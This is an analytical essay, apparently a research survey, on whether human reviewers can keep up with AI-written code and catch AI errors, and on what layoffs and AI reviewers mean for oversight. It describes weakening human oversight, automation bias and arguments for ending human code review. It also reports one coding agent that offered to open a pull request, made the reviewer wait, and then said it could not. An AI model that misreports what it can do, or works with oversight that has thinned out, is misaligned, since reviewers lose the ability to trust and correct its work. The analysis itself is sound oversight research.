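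Quality can also fall before any experienced workers leave. Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, studied a Firestone tyre factory in Illinois during a bitter labour dispute in the mid-1990s. Tyres made there during the dispute failed more often than those from other plants or other years. The factory produced especially many defective tyres when replacement workers and returning staff worked side by side, but also in early 1994, when the company had demanded wage concessions and the strike had not yet begun. The experienced workers were still there, so resentment is a more likely cause of those early defects than lost expertise. If errors rise after a layoff at a firm that uses AI, low morale among the remaining reviewers could be part of the reason.

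An organisation can cut costs without becoming less safe if it has strong enough checks. When US states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies with stronger incentives to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no decline in safety after the sales, and some measures improved. However, a change of owner is not the same as a layoff, and nuclear plants have detailed written procedures, compulsory training and federal inspectors on site. Few software teams or insurance offices have comparable protection.

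### Can AI hold the knowledge instead?

The nuclear case suggests a reply to worries about lost expertise. If staff write down what they know, an AI system can search those records at any hour and answer anyone who asks. A long-serving engineer may forget why a rule exists, be on holiday when someone asks, or take a job elsewhere.

Two studies suggest that good procedures can make up for some departures. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) analysed 48 months of data from a large US retail chain. Stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but the damage was concentrated in stores that did not follow the company's procedures closely. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) found something similar at a car factory. When the factory added a second shift, the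 new shift's defect rates were soon about as low as those the first shift had taken weeks to reach. Most of what the first shift had learned was evidently in the factory's equipment and routines, where newcomers could use it.

Both cases involve work that people repeat many times, which gives a firm the chance to discover a good method and make it standard. Exceptions go to experts because they are rare, and that also makes them harder to record. An expert may not think of a rare case until it comes up, so asking a departing employee to write down everything useful will miss some of it.

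AI may reduce this difficulty because it can learn from examples without anyone writing rules. Ide and Talamàs argue that trained AI models hold something like the unwritten knowledge of human experts in their parameters, the numbers set during training. A firm can run as many copies of a model as its computing power allows, whereas a human expert can do only one task at a time.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI tool that had learned from past conversations suggested replies as agents dealt with customers. On average, the agents solved about 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced gained most, apparently because the tool passed on the best agents' habits. The most experienced gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. So AI can spread knowledge that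 nobody had put into a manual, but this tool had thousands of recorded conversations to learn from. A special arrangement with one bank may have left only an old email, or no record at all.

Experienced programmers have said that AI tools often miss unwritten knowledge about a project, such as the need to stay compatible with older versions. Rohde discusses a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which open-source developers reported this problem while working on large projects they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than current coding agents, so the 19% figure is out of date. The complaint about unwritten knowledge may still hold, because a more capable agent can search much more of a project's history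 but cannot find reasons that nobody recorded.

Firms can record more of what their engineers know by asking them to write down why they made a decision as well as what they changed, and to add an automated test whenever they find an exception. Chat threads, support tickets and old code reviews hold many other explanations, and AI makes them much easier to search. With such records, a new reviewer might find the partner bank's rule in seconds.

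Records need upkeep, though, and the person who would have noticed an error may have left. At Amazon, for example, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A wrong page does more harm when an AI reads it, because the AI may repeat the mistake in every task that involves the subject, while a long-serving colleague might have known to ignore the page.

Oversight also needs people who can judge the AI's answers. Ide and Talamàs describe the knowledge in an AI's parameters as codified for machines but not for humans. The AI may be able to do the work with that knowledge, but a reviewer cannot read the parameters to check whether they include the rounding rule. If the AI holds the only usable copy of the firm's knowledge, staff have nothing independent to compare its answers with. Written records are better for checking because a person can open the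 original document.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) also treat records and people as separate requirements. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including aviation, banking and defence, one of whom compared generative AI to "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant checking. From the interviews they built a model of how an organisation establishes trust in AI-assisted engineering. One of its eight dimensions covers whether people can trace and understand what the AI did, and another covers whether the workforce can keep up its abilities. A firm might score well on the first and badly on the second if it recorded every decision but had few people left who could judge whether those decisions were good. Bosch and colleagues propose that problems arise when an organisation gives AI more authority than its other dimensions can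 support, but they leave this hypothesis for later studies to test.

Documentation is also a poor substitute for a manager's authority. A junior reviewer who finds the rounding rule in an old ticket still has to persuade someone to delay the release. The engineer who negotiated the rule, and could have explained the consequences of breaking it, may no longer be there.

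## Can human reviewers keep up with AI-written code?

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company from late July to late August 2026. Of the respondents, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of code review had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, while 22% said it had become easier. Not every part of reviewing got worse. The table shows the share of respondents who now meet each problem more or less often than before.

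| Problem | More often | Less often | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | Worse |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% | Worse |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | Worse |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% | Worse |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | Worse |
| The author gave too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% | Unclear |
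| The code broke the team's conventions | 33% | 34% | Unclear |
| A change went in before the reviewer could look at it | 19% | 14% | Unclear |
| The same mistakes appeared in several changes | 24% | 32% | Better |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% | Better |
| The description lacked context | 20% | 47% | Better |

Authors who use AI therefore seem to describe their changes better and repeat fewer mistakes, but they send larger changes and understand them less well.

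These figures are somewhat uncertain because only 9% of the 28,130 people Newman and colleagues emailed responded. Developers who were struggling may have been keener to answer, or too busy to. Of the 2,590 people who took part, only 242 to 317 answered each comparison in the table. The 24 developers interviewed, most chosen for their heavy review loads, gave a bleaker account than the survey respondents did, describing more repeated mistakes and more authors who passed review comments straight to an AI agent. The burden may therefore fall mainly on a small group of busy reviewers, and an average would hide their difficulties.

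The interviews also help explain why a single review can take more effort. Reviewers used to read a change more or less closely depending on who wrote it. One interviewee said every change now needs the scrutiny once reserved for an intern's code, because a reviewer cannot tell how much of it the author has checked. In addition, 44% of respondents said authors discuss design with reviewers less before submitting a change, while 20% disagreed. Design problems that a conversation might once have settled therefore reach the reviewer in finished code. Of the respondents, 56% feel more mentally drained by review than before, and 24% do not.

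Part of the change may be for the better. In the survey, 71% said their reviews now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and some interviewees said this was because AI tools remove small faults before a person looks at the code. Reviewers may miss little by skipping details that these tools have already checked. But reviewers who used AI to help them did not find it easier to keep up.

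### What one company's records show

Survey answers depend on memory and mood, so records of the work are a useful check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year, using AI tools that the company paid for without limit.

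The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

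For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. Based on the percentages above, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, while the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore doing more detailed reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless, since a reviewer can read the code closely and find nothing wrong. But a smaller share of reviews included comments even as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so it seems unlikely that reviewers gave every one the same attention as before.

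This company had strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, and He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The case is relevant to job cuts mainly because the number of reviewers grew while the share of code that people reviewed fell. The increase in code was therefore enough to lower that share without any loss of reviewers.

### Who reviews agents' work in open source

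Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can see who commented on each one. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 59% had comments only from AI agents, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. People had visibly taken part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

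Duma and colleagues also looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In those projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones. People took part in reviewing a similar share of all pull requests from each group, about 30% and 31%. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The lack of review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code.

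The counts also miss some oversight. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a project maintainer may have read it and approved it silently. In the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals made up more than half of all human reviews, so the undercount could be large.

The two groups differ more in what people do during a review. When an agent wrote the code, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with about 2% for human-written code. Humans were the only reviewers on 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 25% of the reviewed human ones. Counting comments can therefore make human review look deeper than it is, because a reviewer can tell an agent to rerun the tests without judging its code.

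Conversations about agents' code also tend to run longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a human reviewer started had 11.8% more exchanges when an agent had written the code than when a person had. The difference is small for one conversation, since the average for human-written code was only 1.76 comments, but it adds up when agents produce several times as much code. Part of the extra effort goes on dealing with the agents' own limitations. In one case, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and, after the reviewer had waited for it, explained that it could not create one.

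### Whether reviewers become less careful

A reviewer who checks dozens of changes written by coding agents may start to trust the agents, with or without good reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents, mostly during the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last.

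In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they interpret as a longer wait in the queue rather than more time spent reading.

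However, the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to write.

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. If doubt remained after a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, respondents also relied less on passing tests and more on working through the critical cases themselves, which takes time.

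These answers describe what people intend to do, whereas Yu and colleagues recorded what people did. Both could be accurate if agents' changes increasingly meet a higher standard, or if reviewers hold to their standards when they have time and lower them when the queue is long. The records from He and colleagues are consistent with either explanation. Pull requests labelled as AI-written attracted about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same author in the same month, even as the company let more code through without human review.

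Open-source projects can also turn work away. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second article from the same survey, reports that reviewers were more likely to postpone or refuse a change if nobody had explained its purpose, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. They did not reject changes merely because AI had written them. The article also cites an analysis of 294 projects in which the share of one-time contributors' changes that maintainers merged fell about 18% below its expected level. Refusing a change is harder for an engineer at a company, because the author is a colleague and a manager may be waiting for the feature.

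### Does agents' code need as much checking?

A drop in human review would matter less if agents made fewer mistakes, because their code would need less oversight. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents with 4,027 by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days to see whether developers reverted (undid) them.

Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent from Cognition. The other three agents (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) did not differ clearly from people in their revert rates. Kraishan also searched the new code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into a program, and found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its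 pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people.

So agents' code was often no worse than human code, and sometimes better. But developers choose which tasks to give agents and may pick the simpler ones, so this doesn't show that agents are as reliable as people at the same tasks. Only merged code can be reverted, so a low revert rate may also partly reflect reviewers having already rejected the worst changes. The data end in July 2025, and current agents are much more capable, but people also trust them with larger tasks.

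A higher volume of changes can offset Codex's lower revert rate. A team that merges 100 human-written changes can expect to revert about 11 or 12. If it instead merges 200 changes from an agent with Codex's record, it can expect to revert about 12. But reviewers don't know in advance which 12 those will be, so they have to look through 200 changes instead of 100.

The company with the productivity target had a similar experience. As its output rose, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) fell slightly. He et al. also found no sign that developers had to fix AI-written code unusually often in the two weeks after merging it. However, reverts per developer grew by an estimated 40%, while the number of pull requests grew by 80%. Counts of reverts and quick fixes also miss outages, code that becomes harder to maintain, and faults that nobody notices for months.

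*The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) reports a worse outcome, a 28% rise in bugs per pull request, based on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI creates problems that firms need to measure. It also counts reported bugs, while He and colleagues counted reverts, and one can rise without the other. The evidence on quality is therefore mixed, and it gives no strong reason to think that demand for oversight has fallen enough to offset the extra volume.

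### Why a queue can suddenly get long

When more changes arrive, reviewers may leave each one waiting longer. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why the wait can jump. If changes arrive at random and reviews take varying amounts of time, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose 24 changes arrive each day and six reviewers can handle five each. The team can review 30 changes a day, six more than arrive, so the mean wait for a completed review is 1/6 of a day, or 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. If the firm lays off one reviewer, capacity falls to 25 and the mean wait rises to a full day. The team has lost 17% of its capacity, but the wait is six times as long because spare capacity has shrunk from six changes a day to one. If a second reviewer leaves, the team can handle only 20 changes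 a day, and the backlog grows by four every day.

The same layoff would have had little effect if fewer changes were coming in. The table gives the mean time for the same team before and after the volume of changes doubles.

| Changes per day | Six reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 24 | 80 minutes | 480 minutes |

The layoff alone adds 10 minutes of delay and the doubled volume alone adds 53, but together they add 453. Because most of the delay comes from the combination, blaming either the AI or the layoff for all of it would be misleading. A firm whose earlier cuts did no harm might also conclude that it can safely lose another reviewer, even though those cuts were harmless only because the team had time to spare then.

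The formula simplifies by treating the reviewers as one very fast person. If six people work side by side on different changes, the mean time with 24 arrivals is about 0.29 days. With five people, it is about 1.1 days, so it grows nearly fourfold rather than sixfold. The formula also assumes that any reviewer can take any change. If only one person understands the payments code, that person has a separate queue, which teammates with spare time can't shorten.

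Reviewers can also keep the queue short by reading less of each change. In the example, five reviewers who each handle six changes a day instead of five have the same capacity as the original six. The average review drops from 96 minutes to 80, and the wait returns to what it was before the layoff. A firm that tracks only waiting times would see no effect from the cut. The firm could get the same result by letting five of the 24 daily changes through without human review.

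He and colleagues studied a company that did something close to this. They measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished, counting from the first saved piece of code. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. But for pull requests with written comments from a person, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell mainly because more code skipped this slower kind of review, not because careful review had become faster.

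Faros reports much larger delays. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the often-quoted 2025 figures, which are that developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests while review time rose by 91%. Those numbers predate most of the current coding agents. For 2026, *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median time a pull request spends in review was 441.5% higher with high AI adoption than with low. Teams that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, such as how fast they are growing, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge. That comparison is more careful, but it leaves out any delay that a crowded queue causes for all pull requests alike.

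### How much of the strain comes from job cuts?

None of these studies measured the effect of job cuts on review. Newman and colleagues asked how review had changed since developers began writing code with AI. The company in He and colleagues' study gained reviewers. Many open-source reviewers are volunteers, whom a project cannot lay off. The evidence therefore supports the claim that when AI greatly increases the amount of code, people review a smaller share of it, even if nobody leaves.

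Cuts still make a difference. In the queue model, losing a reviewer hurts a team most when it has little spare time, and a higher volume of code to review reduces that time. But this is a prediction from a model, and the size of the effect depends on who leaves. In He and colleagues' data, a few reviewers handled so many pull requests that they distorted the monthly averages.

Firms already have the records to test this prediction. If it is right, among teams with similar growth in AI-written code, those that lost reviewers should have longer waits for review, fewer written comments or more code without human review.

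### When nobody can read every line

Some projects have so much code that keeping or losing one reviewer hardly affects how much of it people can read. Bun is a set of tools for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In 2026 its developers moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

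To read that many lines in 11 eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 6,100 an hour, or 100 a minute, and do nothing else. If a careful reader manages 200 lines an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, the job would take 2,675 hours, or about 334 working days. Finishing within the 11 days would have required about 30 full-time readers, or 12 at 500 lines an hour. The Rust version may be longer or shorter than the Zig original, but not by enough for one person to read it in that time.

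The supervision must therefore have relied on something other than reading every line. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlights the project's trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults in the work. Such methods suit a port well because the old program shows what the new one should do. If both produce the same results in many tests, that is good evidence that the new code works, even if no person has read it. A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone first has to decide what the correct result would be.

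Sumner had worked on Bun since 2021 and knew its history of crashes and bugs. This knowledge helps a supervisor decide which tests to trust and which parts of the code to read closely. Another firm could copy the method and have one engineer supervise a large project, but the result might depend heavily on which engineer it had kept.

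## How well do people catch AI errors when they do look?

A reviewer can read every line of a change and still miss its errors. Companies can rarely tell from their own records how often this happens, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in AI output and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants fixed 28 (39%).

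In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the automated ones, but often it could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

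In 79% of the cases where a silent defect got through, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had noticed the defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised it and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that a program's result must meet. If AI writes good assertions, a reviewer could save time by checking those instead of reading the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, whether AI-written assertions were correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and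 were about equally confident in both cases.

The programmers accepted about half of the wrong assertions. One concerned a function that lists the items two lists have in common. The assertion looked sensible but failed if a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Adding a plain English explanation didn't improve their accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of the condition made them less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but a newer model's mistakes would not necessarily be easier to see.

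### Automation bias

Some errors are hard to spot whoever made them. People also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when they have information that contradicts it. Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can change the AI's advice and see whether a doctor's judgement changes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. This gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad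 advice. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a study of 223 health professionals that measured these effects separately. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI.

Training doesn't reliably prevent people from missing AI errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group got recommendations without errors and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored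 73.3%. The gap was probably larger in those three cases, since the averages also include the three cases without planted errors.

Some experts are harder to mislead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix their own mistake. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make wrong advice mislead them more often, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

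The effort required also affects how many errors people catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took more work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as written by AI or by a person made no clear difference, so the difficulty of checking may matter more than trust in machines.

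Even someone who recognises the right answer may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A code reviewer might similarly note a concern and then approve the change anyway.

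### When errors are rare

People pay less attention the longer they watch for something that seldom happens. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses it to argue that a researcher who works safely at nine in the morning may not do so later in the day. People may therefore supervise an AI less carefully when it is more reliable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant examined CVs less carefully, and judged them less well, than recruiters whose assistant was deliberately imperfect.

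Seeing an AI agent fail can make people cautious again, but perhaps not for long. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive. It fits Kasneci and Kasneci's warning that severe failures may be too rare to correct the excess trust that builds up through routine success.

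False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and reviewers judge them as accurately as Kaufman and Murali's programmers judged assertions. They would flag about 25 of the defective changes and about 250 of the 950 good ones. That is ten false alarms for each real defect they caught, and every false alarm takes up a colleague's time. The reviewers would have good reason to flag fewer changes, but they would then miss more real defects.

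In the experiments, errors were much more common than this. About half of the assertions were wrong, and so were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Reviewers at work see fewer errors and might catch a smaller share of them, but they have more reason to care. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking.

Feedback may also help. Participants in that experiment saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the improvement. They didn't run extra checks more often in the second half, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they recognised more of the defects. Reviewers at work seldom get feedback this quickly, since a fault they miss may take months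 to appear.

### How much expertise helps

Three of the experiments compared people with different levels of experience. One, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed nine radiologists brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms, some of them incorrectly. Without the AI's marks, readers at every experience level rated 60% to 63% of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable. The table shows the results with the marks, alongside those for mammograms and code.

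| Task | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent code defects fixed | 17% | 39% | 57% |
| Mammograms rated correctly despite wrong AI advice | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable despite a false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |

On the first two tasks, the most experienced group did two to three times as well as the least experienced. On the third, false AI findings did not change the most experienced radiologists' rate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among radiographers. But even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI was wrong.

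The groups were small, with seven programmers who rated themselves advanced and six who rated themselves beginners. In the larger experiment by Kaufman and Murali, neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who judged assertions accurately. Experience may matter less for a short logical puzzle than for working out what could go wrong in a whole task. People who often delegated work to AI agents fixed no more silent defects than people who rarely did.

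None of these experiments measured institutional knowledge. The programmers were judging unfamiliar code, and everything they needed to find the fault was in front of them, whereas the partner bank's rounding rule in the payments example was unwritten. The experiments may understate what a firm loses when a reviewer who knows its systems leaves. They are better evidence of the value of general skill, which a firm can replace by hiring.

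### The case against relying on human checkers

Many laws and policies assume that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies base certain high-impact decisions on facial recognition only if those decisions get "meaningful human review".

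Green concluded that people largely cannot do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms ask of them. Such a requirement can then do harm by creating a false sense of security about a faulty algorithm. Agencies and vendors can also blame the algorithm's errors on the junior employee assigned to catch them. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead.

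Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily and may be impossible in some settings, but argue that organisations can make it effective if they give overseers what the job requires. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a less demanding standard than catching every mistake. Green's criticism is also limited to people who judge one decision at a time, so it doesn't cover auditors who look at many decisions together.

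Some human review clearly works. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical appointments, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said, though even then missing information is harder to notice than a wrong word. Similarly, a code reviewer can compare a port like Bun's with the original code, but seldom has anything like that to check a new feature against.

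Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination beat both when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's models, so the sizes of these effects may be different now. If the pattern holds, the case for having a person approve each decision gets weaker as AI improves. There would still be a case for having people look for the rare mistakes that AI makes with confidence, since average accuracy can hide a few very damaging failures.

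### What weak checking means for job cuts

Human checking was fallible long before AI, so firms that cut reviewers are losing an imperfect safeguard. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not report it.

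A hypothetical example shows how much that safeguard might matter. Suppose 5% of changes are defective. A team that reviews 1,000 changes and catches 60% of the defects misses 20 of 50. If AI triples the volume and reviewers, with less time for each change, catch only 40%, they miss 90 of 150.

| Changes | Share of defects caught | Defects present | Defects caught | Defects let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
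| 1,000 | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 40% | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0% (no reviewers) | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Of the 70 extra defects, 40 would get through even if reviewers stayed as careful as before. The other 30 come from the lower catch rate.

If the firm dismissed all its reviewers and put nothing in their place, another 60 defects would get through. The increase would be 150 if the reviewers had been catching everything, so weak checking makes the cuts less harmful. But even if the firm keeps every reviewer, 90 defects still reach customers. A firm that cites human review as evidence of its safety may be claiming more protection than it has.

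Less careful reviewers can still be worth keeping when there is a lot to review. In the example, they catch 60 defects, twice as many as the more careful reviewers caught at the lower volume, because there are three times as many to find. Whether that justifies their salaries depends on how much the defects would cost. Catching a single wrong payment rule could justify them, even though catching 60 misplaced buttons might not.

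Which reviewers a firm keeps may matter as much as how many. If reviewers caught defects at the rate of the advanced programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, about 64 of the 150 defects would get through, compared with 125 at the beginners' rate. These rates come from a handful of people working on small tasks, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a firm that replaced its expert reviewers with the same number of beginners could let through nearly twice as many defects.

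## Can AI reviewers replace the people who were cut?

A firm that cuts reviewers can give their work to AI. If the AI catches as many errors as they did, the cut doesn't widen the oversight gap. The gap might even narrow, since an AI reviewer takes minutes and can look at every change.

### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* argues that human review of agents' code gives little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that may show up only when someone runs all the tests or traces how data moves through the program. A person reading the changes has trouble finding these errors and tends to approve code that looks right and passes its tests.

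Human review also can't keep pace with agents. The experiments with planted defects and the records of the company that He and colleagues studied support both points. Review also takes 10% to 15% of developers' hours at large organisations, which is equivalent to 100 to 150 full-time jobs at a firm with 1,000 developers.

Under the proposed alternative, an independent agent would review each change, and people would step in when the agent is unsure. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. This would end routine human review but keep some reviewers.

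*The End of Code Review* contains no new experiment. Its main evidence of what agents can do is that the best ones resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. In those tasks, someone has already noticed and described the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice it unprompted.

### Companies that let agents review

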